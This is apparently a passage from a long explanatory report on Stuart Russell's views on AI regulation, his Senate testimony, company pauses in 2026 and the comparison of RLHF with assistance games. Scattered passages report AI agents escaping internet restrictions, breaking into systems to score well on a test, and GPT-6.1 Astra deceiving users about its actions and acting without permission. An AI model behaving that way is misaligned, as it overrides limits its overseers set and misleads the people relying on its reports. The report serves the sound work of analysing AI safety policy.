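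In February 2026 he called on governments to pull the brakes, as AFP paraphrased him in *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, carried by Business Recorder. He thought world leaders had to act together. He later supported a letter in which more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies warned of enormous risks to humanity. He told NDTV that people should take the researchers "literally, at face value".

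### Why he rejects a speed limit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow AI progress enough for safety work to keep up, but said this did not mean stopping training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access much like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
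2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach a wider international agreement.

Russell told NDTV a few days later that slowing down was the wrong way to think about the problem. He compared slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that a developer could cross only by showing that its system had the necessary safety properties, as with aeroplanes and medicines.

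The comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, who wants to use the extra time to learn how to avoid the cliff. Suppose dangerous systems are t years away at the present pace, and safety research needs s years. Slowing down is enough if

new pace ÷ present pace ≤ t ÷ s

If t is two years, cutting the speed from 60 to 40 gives developers three years. That is enough if the research takes two and a half years, but not if it takes four. Amodei thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

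Nobody knows t or s, so nobody can calculate a safe speed. A barrier doesn't depend on these estimates, since the developer has to wait however long the research takes. But it requires a reliable way to tell whether a system is safe. Without one, the barrier would either let dangerous systems through or block all systems.

Russell and Amodei also disagree about whether language models can be made safe. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei's strategy works only if good management and moderate caution are enough to make the risks acceptable. Russell, who called the usual way of training these models "intrinsically unsafe", has little reason to think more time would help unless developers changed the design. If he is right, his barrier could stop new language models permanently, making it much stricter than the pause proposed in 2023.

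Even so, Russell told NDTV that a barrier was "really what [Amodei is] asking for". This interpretation is as generous as his reading of Altman in 2023. Amodei's plan would have evaluators inspect and report, but it doesn't clearly give them the power to stop a release.

Russell still hasn't settled whether rules should prevent dangerous systems from being built or only from being released. In the same interview, he first described conditions for releasing a system, then said countries need guarantees that dangerous systems "cannot be built, let alone deployed". His comparison with aeroplanes fits only rules on release, because manufacturers may build and test an aircraft before regulators approve it for passengers.

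Aviation also shows how a barrier can fail. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died. AI regulators would likewise depend on companies for much of their information. Russell's barrier would also need trustworthy officials. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raised a similar concern about Amodei's later proposals, saying that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it.

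### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group in September, according to The Indian Express. It paused training of its top models again later that month, after an agent got past internet restrictions.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. The company wanted to improve the model's security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei asked Congress to go further and require a waiting period before companies use a new model to help build its successors.

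| Proposal or action | What has to stop | When it can resume |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Russell's barrier, September 2026 | Releasing a system, and perhaps building it | When the developer shows that it is safe |
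| OpenAI's first pause, 2026 | Training GPT-6 Astra | When OpenAI decides, after about two weeks in practice |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Pretraining its next model | In January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Using a new model to help build its successors | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends the wait |

Amodei's proposed law comes closest to Russell's barrier, because it would let an agency delay a model's release. But the release would go ahead unless the agency objected, whereas Russell wants the model held back until its developer proves it safe.

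The companies' pauses are much weaker than what he asked for. Each company chose the length of its pause and could end it, and none of the pauses bound a competitor. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced its delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, although it is about a quarter of the minimum in the 2023 letter.

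OpenAI came closer to Russell's idea when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision he welcomed. According to The Information, it did so because tests showed that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. But OpenAI had set the safety standard itself, and no law would have stopped it from releasing the model.

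## What did he ask the US Senate to do?

On 25 July 2023, four months after the pause letter, Russell told the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law what rules he wanted. Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei testified alongside him. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, said he didn't think a pause was going to happen, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers, and he wanted the witnesses to help write "real laws, enforceable laws".

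### What the three witnesses feared

All three thought people might lose control of AI, but Amodei spent most of his time on a more immediate danger. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to find out whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. Models at the time could supply some of this knowledge, though unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years. He offered senators further details only in private, so outsiders couldn't check the finding.

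Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave more attention to loss of control and warned that no advanced AI system was demonstrably safe against it. He told the senators that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but didn't explain how he had calculated this.

| Witness | Main fear | When | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | People using AI to make biological weapons | 2 to 3 years | Security for chips and models, compulsory safety tests, money for research on testing |
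| Bengio | Loss of control over superhuman AI | A few years to a couple of decades | Licences, as much spending on safety as on capabilities, secure labs to develop defences against rogue AI |
| Russell | Loss of control over machines more powerful than people | No date | A new agency, and removal from the market for systems that break the rules |

Amodei accepted that strict rules, which would restrict his own company, might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. He would let a company release a model once it had passed a rigorous set of tests, but Russell wanted engineers to be able to work out in advance how a system will behave, as they can with an aircraft's autopilot.

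### Rules for what AI systems do

Russell proposed an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* groups this with measures against deepfakes and impersonation. He admitted at the hearing that it is very hard to recognise a short machine-written text if somebody wants to hide its origin. He mentioned one remedy from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, under which developers would store an encrypted copy of everything their models write. A social media platform could then check a new post against the store without seeing private conversations. But someone running an open model at home could choose not to take part.

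Senator Amy Klobuchar objected that a small label at the end of a fake political video comes too late. Russell suggested putting a big red frame around machine-made images.

He also wanted a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. He thought a general ban on autonomous weapons would be politically difficult, but he saw an opportunity with nuclear weapons, because the United States and China had both said that AI should not be involved in launch decisions. He wanted the ban to cover civilian devices too, such as a security camera with a gun. In its simplest form, the ban would forbid computers to control any device designed to cause physical harm. That wording is clear but far too broad, because it would cover even guided missiles that a person had aimed and fired.

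Providers would also have to include a shut-off mechanism, show that it works, and use it if a system copied itself or broke into other computers. The mechanism would have to stop the copies too. This would be valuable, since a provider can't unplug a system running on other people's machines. But the provider has to notice the problem first. OpenAI took at least ten days to trace the July 2026 break-ins to its agents, and even a perfect shut-off mechanism wouldn't have helped until then.

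Russell proposed that any system that broke certain rules be removed from the market immediately, with a possible fine for its provider. His examples of unacceptable behaviour included self-replication, breaking into computers, defaming real people and helping terrorists build biological weapons. Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House. Russell complained that they had promised only to "give significant attention" to several kinds of unacceptable behaviour.

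Russell wanted the threat of removal to make companies spend their own money on safety because, he said, no government agency could match the sums going into AI. A company that had to withdraw its product until it could show that a violation would never happen again might go out of business. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to understand their systems or, if they couldn't, to build different ones.

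All three witnesses agreed that companies should have to report serious incidents. Russell pointed out that a regulator needs such reports before it can order a recall. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that consumers often ignore recalls. Ignored recalls are less of a problem for a chatbot on a company's servers, because the company can turn it off for everyone, than for a model that people have downloaded.

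### Licences, a new agency and a treaty

Russell wanted the government to license AI providers and to register hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He argued that this need not be burdensome, since about 50,000 new restaurants open in the US each year even though each needs about ten kinds of permit. The comparison is limited because inspectors know what a safe kitchen looks like, whereas Russell told the senators that nobody yet knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

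He wanted a single agency to make the rules because Congress would be too slow. The European Union had needed to add a new section on language models to its draft AI Act because its drafters hadn't foreseen them. An agency would also bring expertise into government and give the United States one voice in international talks. Bengio agreed, while Amodei didn't mind whether a new agency or an existing one did the job, as long as it happened quickly.

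Blumenthal himself raised the serious objection that agencies often end up serving the industries they regulate. He also wanted to let individuals sue AI companies, and the witnesses nodded.

Russell had his own doubts about enforcement. He estimated that companies commit hundreds of billions of federal crimes a year, possibly a trillion, by making automated calls to people on the national Do Not Call list. A trillion would be about eight calls a day for every American, so he was surely exaggerating. But he was right that a rule achieves little if nobody enforces it. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether the AI industry was mature enough to regulate itself, he said no.

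He also asked for a law giving researchers access to companies' data. He had spent three years negotiating such access with a large platform, which pulled out at the end. An OECD official told him he was about the tenth person to report the same experience.

Russell also wanted one international body to coordinate regulation and another to coordinate safety research. He thought agreement was possible because every state wants AI to remain under human control. He had visited China a month before the hearing, and told the senators that Americans slightly overstated the threat from Chinese developers, who were mostly building inferior copies of US systems. This may have been fair in 2023, but if Amodei's estimate of the US lead is right, it no longer was by late 2026.

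For the longer term, Russell asked for research on systems that are safe by design, which governments could make compulsory once they exist. He listed four approaches:

- machines that learn what people prefer, including the assistance games in *Human Compatible*
- "oracles" that can answer only by sound logical or probabilistic reasoning
- systems made of well-understood parts, so that engineers can derive the behaviour of the whole
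- formal methods, which computer scientists use to prove that a program meets its specification

He thought an oracle of this kind couldn't deceive people or give incorrect answers. That claim is too strong, because sound reasoning from a false premise can lead to a false answer.

Russell had little confidence in the methods companies were already using, such as RLHF. He wrote that if they were nuclear plants, they would leak radioactivity continuously and "explode frequently".

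### Computers that refuse unproven software

Laws don't stop people who are willing to break them, so Russell also proposed changing computers themselves. An ordinary computer runs any program unless it recognises the program as malicious. He wanted computers that run nothing unless they can confirm that it is safe. They would work like this:

1. Someone defines a safety property precisely enough for a computer to check it.
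2. A developer writes a program and attaches a mathematical proof that the program has this property.
3. Before running the program, the user's computer checks the proof against it.
4. If the proof contains a mistake, or no longer fits because someone has changed the program, the computer refuses to run it.

The method is called proof-carrying code, and the computer scientist George Necula described it in 1997. It works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Similarly, it is easier to multiply 101 by 103 than to discover that they are the factors of 10,403.

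As an invented example, suppose a program adds up ten numbers stored at memory addresses 500 to 509, and the safety property is that it reads nothing else. The program keeps a counter, i, which starts at 0. It reads address 500 + i, adds 1 to i, and stops when i reaches 10. The proof states that 0 ≤ i ≤ 9 whenever the program reads a number, so

500 ≤ 500 + i ≤ 509

The computer can confirm this from the program's instructions without running them.

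Russell suggested starting with something simpler, a digital signature from an authorised software producer. A signature only shows who made a program, however, and somebody has to decide who may sign. He preferred proofs partly because they don't need a licensing authority with that much power. But somebody would still have to choose the safety property, and that choice would determine which programs people could run.

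The plan could work against criminals because they couldn't easily make their own chips to run forbidden software. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. But a criminal could keep using an old computer. Russell admitted that the change would be "a huge lift", and suggested that software companies could speed it up by making new versions of their products only for the new machines.

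Language models create another difficulty because a model's behaviour depends mainly on its parameters, which the program that runs it loads as data. The program is fairly short, and a developer might well prove that it uses only its own memory. But a computer that checked only the program would run a dangerous model as readily as a harmless one. The proof would have to cover the parameters too, and nobody knows how to write one that would rule out harmful behaviour by a large model.

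### The statement of December 2023

On 6 December 2023 Russell submitted a shorter statement to a forum on AI organised by Senate leader Charles Schumer. Participants were to spend an hour on long-term risks and another on solutions (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). Russell referred participants to his July proposals and concentrated on one principle, that developers must rigorously demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them.

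He had stated the same principle in July, but among many other proposals. In July he had also mostly described what should happen after a system did something unacceptable. In December he wanted proof in advance that it wouldn't. He conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement, so he proposed "red lines" as a minimum. A developer would have to prove that its system would not, for example:

- copy itself or break into other computers
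- reveal classified information relevant to national security
- defame real people

Help with biological weapons wasn't on this list, although he discussed the danger elsewhere in the statement.

Russell also made a new demand, that every copy of an open model register itself and contain code that lets a regulator terminate it, because all copies would have to be shut down if the model crossed a red line. But anyone who can strip out an open model's guardrails can probably remove the termination code too. The demand makes sense only if computers refuse to run altered software, or as a reason not to release such models. At the July hearing, he had compared developers of open models to a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets and advises customers not to keep too much in one place.

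Other participants thought the fears behind such proposals were exaggerated. Casado (2023) complained in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* that people were predicting the end of humanity with little or no data, and warned that this could lead to misguided rules that stifle innovation. Ng compared AI to electricity in *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses* and called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar urged policymakers to view grandiose and uncertain claims realistically.

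These objections are reasonable when the only reason given for regulating AI is that it might cause extinction, but they are weaker against red lines, because a company shouldn't sell software that breaks into computers even if humanity is in no danger.

### Can anyone prove that a model will never cross a red line?

Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will avoid a forbidden behaviour. A proof needs an exact definition of that behaviour, and defamation is especially hard to define exactly. ChatGPT once falsely stated that an Australian mayor had been convicted of paying bribes. The same sentence about someone else could be true, so a computer can't tell from the words alone whether they are defamatory.

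The proof would also have to cover everything a user might write. Testing can't do that, and a general argument would require an understanding of the network that researchers mostly don't have.

Russell's rule is compatible with a theorem that critics could also cite against it, published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953. The theorem implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever do some particular thing. Under Russell's rule, each developer needs a proof for only one program, and can design the program to make the proof easier. However, regulators would reject some harmless programs because nobody could prove them safe.

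For some red lines, it may be easier to prove that the software around the model prevents violations. If that software has no way to send data to other computers, the model can't copy itself to them, whatever its parameters are. But a model without internet access can't book flights or look up the news, so it would be less useful to customers. This approach also wouldn't prevent defamation, because a chatbot has to send text to its users.

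A regulator could accept strong statistical evidence instead of a proof, but a system that met that standard could still commit the single violation that requires its removal. If a chatbot defamed someone in one conversation in a billion and had 100 million conversations a day, it would break the rule about once every ten days.

If regulators applied the defamation rule strictly, it would therefore effectively ban today's chatbots. Anyone who shares Casado's concern about innovation has good reason to oppose it. Russell accepts that some products would have to be withdrawn, because he wants to force companies to develop systems they understand. This could work if companies can develop better designs soon. Amodei likewise hoped that strict standards would make companies race to meet them first. But if better designs are decades away, the rule would mainly stop development in the countries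 that adopted it.

Russell's account of nuclear regulation suggests a compromise. He told the senators that the standard for a plant was originally one major core accident in 10,000 years, and regulators later raised it to one in a million and then one in 10 million. They didn't demand absolute proof at first. AI regulators could similarly set a limit on defamation and lower it as the technology improves, while being very strict about self-replication and break-ins from the start.

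### What has become law?

The table compares Russell's proposals with laws that the EU and US states had passed by late 2026. The EU's AI Act comes closest to what he wanted, and he advised the team that first drafted it.

| Proposal | Closest legal requirement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right to know | Under the EU AI Act, providers must design chatbots to tell people that they are machines. California has a similar rule for companion chatbots | The EU makes an exception where this is obvious, and California's rule applies only where a user might be misled |
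| No algorithms that decide to kill | None in these laws | The EU AI Act exempts military systems |
| Shut-off mechanism | The EU AI Act requires that people can stop "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring | It doesn't require a shutdown when a system copies itself |
| Removal from the market | The European Commission can tell a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model | Crossing a red line doesn't lead to automatic removal |
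| Licensing and registration | Developers must notify the Commission of their most powerful models, and New York requires developers to register | Developers don't need a licence |
| Proof of safety before release | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU must assess them against legal requirements before sale | Many providers can do the assessment themselves, and most general chatbots aren't in this category |

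The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act also covers safety plans and incident reports. Registration begins in November 2026 and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* and WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (both 2026).

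Illinois passed a narrower law in 2025 that forbids companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. The law is close to Russell's view of chatbots that give medical advice.

Congress has not created the agency he asked for. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal had called the companies' earlier White House commitments "unspecific and unenforceable".

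## Do these claims fit with Human Compatible?

Russell already wanted proof of safety in *Human Compatible*, four years before he called for it in his Senate testimony. Chapter 8 is titled "Provably Beneficial AI". In the preface, he defines the problem of control as keeping absolute power over machines more powerful than people, and he put much the same problem to the senators.

Russell also reused some of the book's stories. His testimony included the one about Rutherford and Szilard, with the same moral in almost the same words. In the book, he compared researchers who denied that AGI was possible to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises that the fuel will run out first. He used the cliff again in September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, but this time the driver offered to slow down. By then Russell was mostly arguing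 with people who expected AGI soon.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell hoped for mathematical proofs about a new kind of machine, like the theorem about the off switch. His later policy proposals use "proof" in a second sense, placing the burden of proof on the company that wants to release a system. A regulator could accept good evidence from trials, as with medicines, so his case for regulation doesn't depend on his theory of how to build safe machines.

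### What he expected before ChatGPT

In 2019 Russell credited deep learning with dramatic advances in speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation since about 2011. But he estimated that superintelligent AI was roughly eighty years away, and noted that most researchers expected it sooner.

He did expect rapid progress in language. On a Carnegie Council podcast recorded in February 2020, Russell said researchers had figured out vision in the 2010s and would figure out language in the 2020s, though not perfectly (Russell and Woodson, 2020). Digital assistants could then turn a question into a search query but couldn't hold a conversation. He thought assistants that could follow people's emails and conversations would help them run their lives, as an executive assistant helps a chief executive. ChatGPT came out less than three years later, so this was a good forecast.

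But he had "no doubt" that researchers would have to solve several major problems before the technology of 2020 could exceed human intelligence. One sign of the gap was that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture, whereas a machine needed thousands or millions.

In a June 2022 interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, five months before ChatGPT, Russell put the median expert forecast for general-purpose AI at about 2045. He called himself "a little more on the conservative side", so he expected it to take more than 23 years. By late 2026 his estimate was one to four years. He had foreseen that machines would learn to use language, but not how much closer to AGI this would seem to bring them.

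The book has been updated once since then. According to CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), a new UK edition with an afterword came out on 28 September 2023. The afterword is about 26 pages long and covers developments from 2019 to 2023, the period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Russell kept the first chapter's forecast that success in the next few years is "quite unlikely".

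### Which breakthroughs did he think were missing?

Russell named four missing breakthroughs in the book's third chapter. The table shows them alongside the problems he mentioned in 2020 and the list he gave the Senate.

| Book, 2019 | Interview, February 2020 | Senate, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Combining knowledge with learning | A consistent internal world model |
| Cumulative learning of concepts and theories | Building concepts on top of concepts | Cumulative learning and discovery |
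| Discovering high-level actions | Making decisions over long timescales | Planning and managing activity over long timescales |
| Managing mental activity | Not mentioned | Not listed separately |

A high-level action, such as flying to Paris, consists of a huge number of small movements. Nobody could plan the trip one muscle movement at a time, so a machine that makes long plans needs to discover high-level actions for itself. Managing mental activity means choosing what to think about and when to stop.

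Language had disappeared from the list by 2023, presumably because LLMs were so fluent. Common sense stayed in a different form, as a consistent model of the world, which would let a system know that an elephant is bigger than a cat. Cumulative learning hardly changed. Managing mental activity was no longer a separate item, although Russell's complaint that LLMs couldn't deliberate for long was closely related to it.

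The similarity of the lists counts in Russell's favour. He mostly judged LLMs by requirements he had set before they became famous. His scepticism would be hard to take seriously if he had invented a new requirement each time a machine met the old one.

### Objectives that nobody chose

In *Human Compatible*, the danger comes from an objective that people specified incorrectly, whereas by 2023 Russell was worried about unknown goals that LLMs might pick up by imitating people.

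In 2023 Russell thought a system trained to imitate people would probably acquire the goals behind their behaviour. In 2020 he had criticised imitation for nearly the opposite reason, because he thought the imitator would lack those goals. He told Woodson that a self-driving car trained only to copy human drivers would fail in unexpected situations. A human driver knows what she wants and roughly how the world works, but the car "doesn't know that people don't like to be dead".

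Both claims could be true, because records of steering and braking contain little about why people drive as they do, whereas people often explain their aims in writing. But Russell didn't make this argument to the Senate, and it would only show that an LLM learns *about* goals. The weak point of his argument about imitation is the step from learning about goals to having them.

The book also explains what it means to have an objective. Russell wrote that a rational agent maximises expected utility, which is how good the results of an action are on average. He added that the agent needn't calculate anything to do this. An eyelid that closes when a finger approaches, for example, is acting rationally. The theory describes outward behaviour, so a language model could have an objective in this sense even if researchers found nothing resembling one inside the network.

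This works only if the agent's choices are reasonably consistent. Russell's example of inconsistency is a person who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza a robot brings, the person would rather have another. A model that argues for climate policies with one user and against them with another has a similar problem if we treat it as one agent, but each conversation may be consistent if we treat it as a separate agent. Russell raised the same question about ants, where the agent could be the single ant or the whole colony.

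Russell's remedy in *Human Compatible* also fits poorly with his claims about language models. CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* summarises the remedy as rebuilding AI on a new foundation, with machines designed to be uncertain about what people prefer. This approach assumes that developers can choose a machine's objective. If large-scale training can give a network goals that nobody intended, then trying to give it the objective of satisfying human preferences could also produce unintended goals.

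Some developers describe their work in ways that make this worry reasonable. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "AI is grown, more than designed." He called the process experimental and said it often surprises the people doing it.

Russell's language about the technology has also changed. In 2022 he told the World Economic Forum that AI "isn't intrinsically good or evil". In February 2026, Mint quoted him as calling the training of LLMs on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe". These statements are compatible because the first is about AI in general and the second is about a particular method. But in the second he attributes the danger to what a machine learns from, whereas in Human Compatible he attributes it mainly to the objective people give the machine.

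### Is RLHF already an assistance game?

RLHF looks like a step towards the book's remedy, because the system learns what people prefer from their judgements. In his Senate testimony, Russell wrote in a footnote that assistance games "include RLHF as a special case", and in the main text he called RLHF and a related method "highly porous". Both statements are right, although they seem to conflict.

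In an assistance game, the machine keeps learning what the person wants. If θ stands for one thing she might want, the machine calculates

P(θ | what she has done) ∝ P(θ) × P(first action | θ) × P(second action | θ) × …

It starts with a probability for θ and multiplies it by how likely each of her actions would be if θ were true. (The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.) Every new action changes the probabilities until the game ends.

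In RLHF, engineers train a network to give each answer a score, r, that fits the raters' choices. They usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so if A's score is one point higher, raters should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

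RLHF is like an assistance game in which people act only at the beginning. Once the raters have finished, the machine gets no more evidence about what people want, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to act differently, and it may as well use its average estimate. Fixing a score and maximising it is a sensible strategy in that restricted game, which is why RLHF can count as a special case of an assistance game.

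Real users keep providing evidence, though. As an invented example, suppose a user asks a chatbot to shorten a report. There is a 60 per cent chance that she wants a light trim and a 40 per cent chance that she wants a single page. The right version is worth 10 to her, the wrong one −10, and answering a question costs her 1. Guessing that she wants a light trim is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. A machine playing an assistance game would ask. But if raters judge one reply at a time and prefer a finished report to a question, RLHF trains the model to guess.

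*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, makes this criticism of RLHF and adds that raters can be wrong about what helps them, which gives a model a reason to deceive them. In an assistance game, the machine's score depends on what the person really wants, so it gains nothing by misleading her into approving a bad result.

The learned score is another weakness. Suppose 1,000 possible answers are equally good, but the network's score for each is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring answer will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With a million answers, it will look nearly 4.9 points better. The harder the system searches for a high score, the more it favors answers whose scores are too high by mistake, which is the King Midas problem again.

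A chatbot trained with RLHF can infer from a conversation what the user probably wants, and it sometimes asks questions. But whether it does so depends on what its training happened to reward. In an assistance game, the machine has a reason to ask whenever the answer is worth more than the trouble of asking.

The same footnote also says that assistance games, Russell's own method, are not nearly developed enough for a government to require them.

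### An assistance game with 10^400 possible goals

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to close that gap. Earlier researchers had mostly studied assistance games with ten or fewer possible goals, often in small two-dimensional worlds. Their game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person wants to build a particular house, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans.

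Both players get the same reward, one point for each correct block they place or remove and minus one for each mistake. The assistant has to work out the plan from what the person does. In one case it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly. The assistant had to learn to predict the plan while also learning to act on its predictions. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing.

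The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and which actions will earn a reward. The program then uses these predictions to look ahead through possible moves, much as AlphaGo does. The researchers tested it with a simulated person on houses that hadn't appeared in training.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
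|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person did 21 per cent less work and completed more of the house. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human, and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation in a process similar to a chatbot's pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

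This is good evidence against the objection that assistance games are too hard to compute outside toy problems, but weaker evidence that they could replace RLHF. The building area measures just 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the researchers only outline how to apply the method to language models. The assistant also trained alongside a model of human behaviour, so it could misread people who behave differently. A realistic model of everyone who uses a chatbot would be far harder to make.

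Another problem is that the researchers fixed part of the reward. The assistant didn't know which house the player wanted, but the reward counted every block equally, so the assistant couldn't learn if a player cared mostly about the front door or simply enjoyed building.

Russell had warned about this kind of mistake in 2020. He told Woodson that an image classifier with about 20,000 categories of object can make 400 million kinds of error, and nobody has written down how bad each one is. Developers had treated all errors as equally bad, and Google's software labelled a person as a gorilla. He wanted classifiers that are uncertain about how bad each error is and ask when it matters. People still have to choose the possibilities a machine considers, and its uncertainty helps only if the truth is among them.

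AssistanceZero also does not make the machine transparent. Its predictions come from a trained neural network, and its good test results are not the proof Russell hoped for in the book.

### Have language models made the book obsolete?

Some of the book's examples look dated. In 2022 Russell described a machine that stops the oceans becoming more acidic with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. If people add a rule about oxygen, it poisons the fish, and if they add a rule about fish, it kills the seaweed. A modern chatbot could easily identify the problem with the first plan. Critics can therefore argue that LLMs have made the King Midas problem obsolete, because the models learn from human writing what people want but forget to mention.

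Russell can reply that knowing what people want is different from trying to achieve it. Some of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack had the common sense to recognise that what they were doing might be unauthorised, but they carried on because they were looking for a way to score well on a test.

In 2020 Russell said that the only reason chess programs don't bribe the referee or hypnotise their opponents is that they're too stupid to think of it. Smarter programs, he said, would find ways to win other than moving the pieces. The Hugging Face attack is very close to what he described.

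Geoffrey Hinton also thinks the older picture applies to current systems. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him saying that their "main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". Hinton fears that they may work out intermediate goals that lead them to want to get rid of people. This fear is much closer to the book's coffee-fetching robot than to Sydney's declaration of love.

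The critics are right about chatbots that only answer questions, since a misunderstanding there usually does limited damage. The book fits better when developers reward a system for results and let it act on its own. Even then the fit isn't exact, because such agents can have unknown goals, as in Russell's testimony, as well as a badly specified reward, as in the book. OpenAI knew what its scoring program rewarded, but investigators still had to infer the agents' goals from their messages and written reasoning.

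### Why he regrets the word "alignment"

OpenAI decided in late September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of why. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

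Russell discussed the decision with The Information in early October. According to InternetUA, he said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He said the term had led people to think the only solution was to build machines that know exactly what people want, which he called unattainable. He also objected to the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

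Russell based *Human Compatible* on the idea that people can't write down everything they want. If they could, the standard model would work and nobody would need a machine that stays uncertain about their goals. The Information's headline, that aligning AI with human goals "might be impossible", makes the same idea sound like despair.

Russell had already given several reasons why a perfect match can't be achieved. No machine can fully satisfy the preferences of the person with the inconsistent taste in pizza. In 2022 he added that people don't always know their own preferences. He had never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he couldn't say whether he wanted a future with durian every day. Preferences also change, sometimes because of what people read, and he said moral philosophers have no good answer to whether a machine should serve a person's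 present preferences or their future ones.

His remedy has also stayed much the same. He told ERR Novaator in late 2026 that an AI system should never be completely certain of its goal, and that when it lacks information, it should act in the interests of humanity as a whole, not only those of its user.

The companies are taking a different approach from Russell's. Pachocki wrote that an aligned AI should act "with honesty and integrity, with love for humanity", according to Tom's Hardware. Russell would presumably ask how anyone could check that a network had learned this, and what it would do where its idea of love differed from ours. A machine that asks before it acts does less harm when its values are slightly wrong.

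GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of not asking permission was therefore a failure in the behaviour that Russell's method is meant to produce. But its predecessor had done better after broadly similar training, so a model can learn to ask without playing an assistance game.

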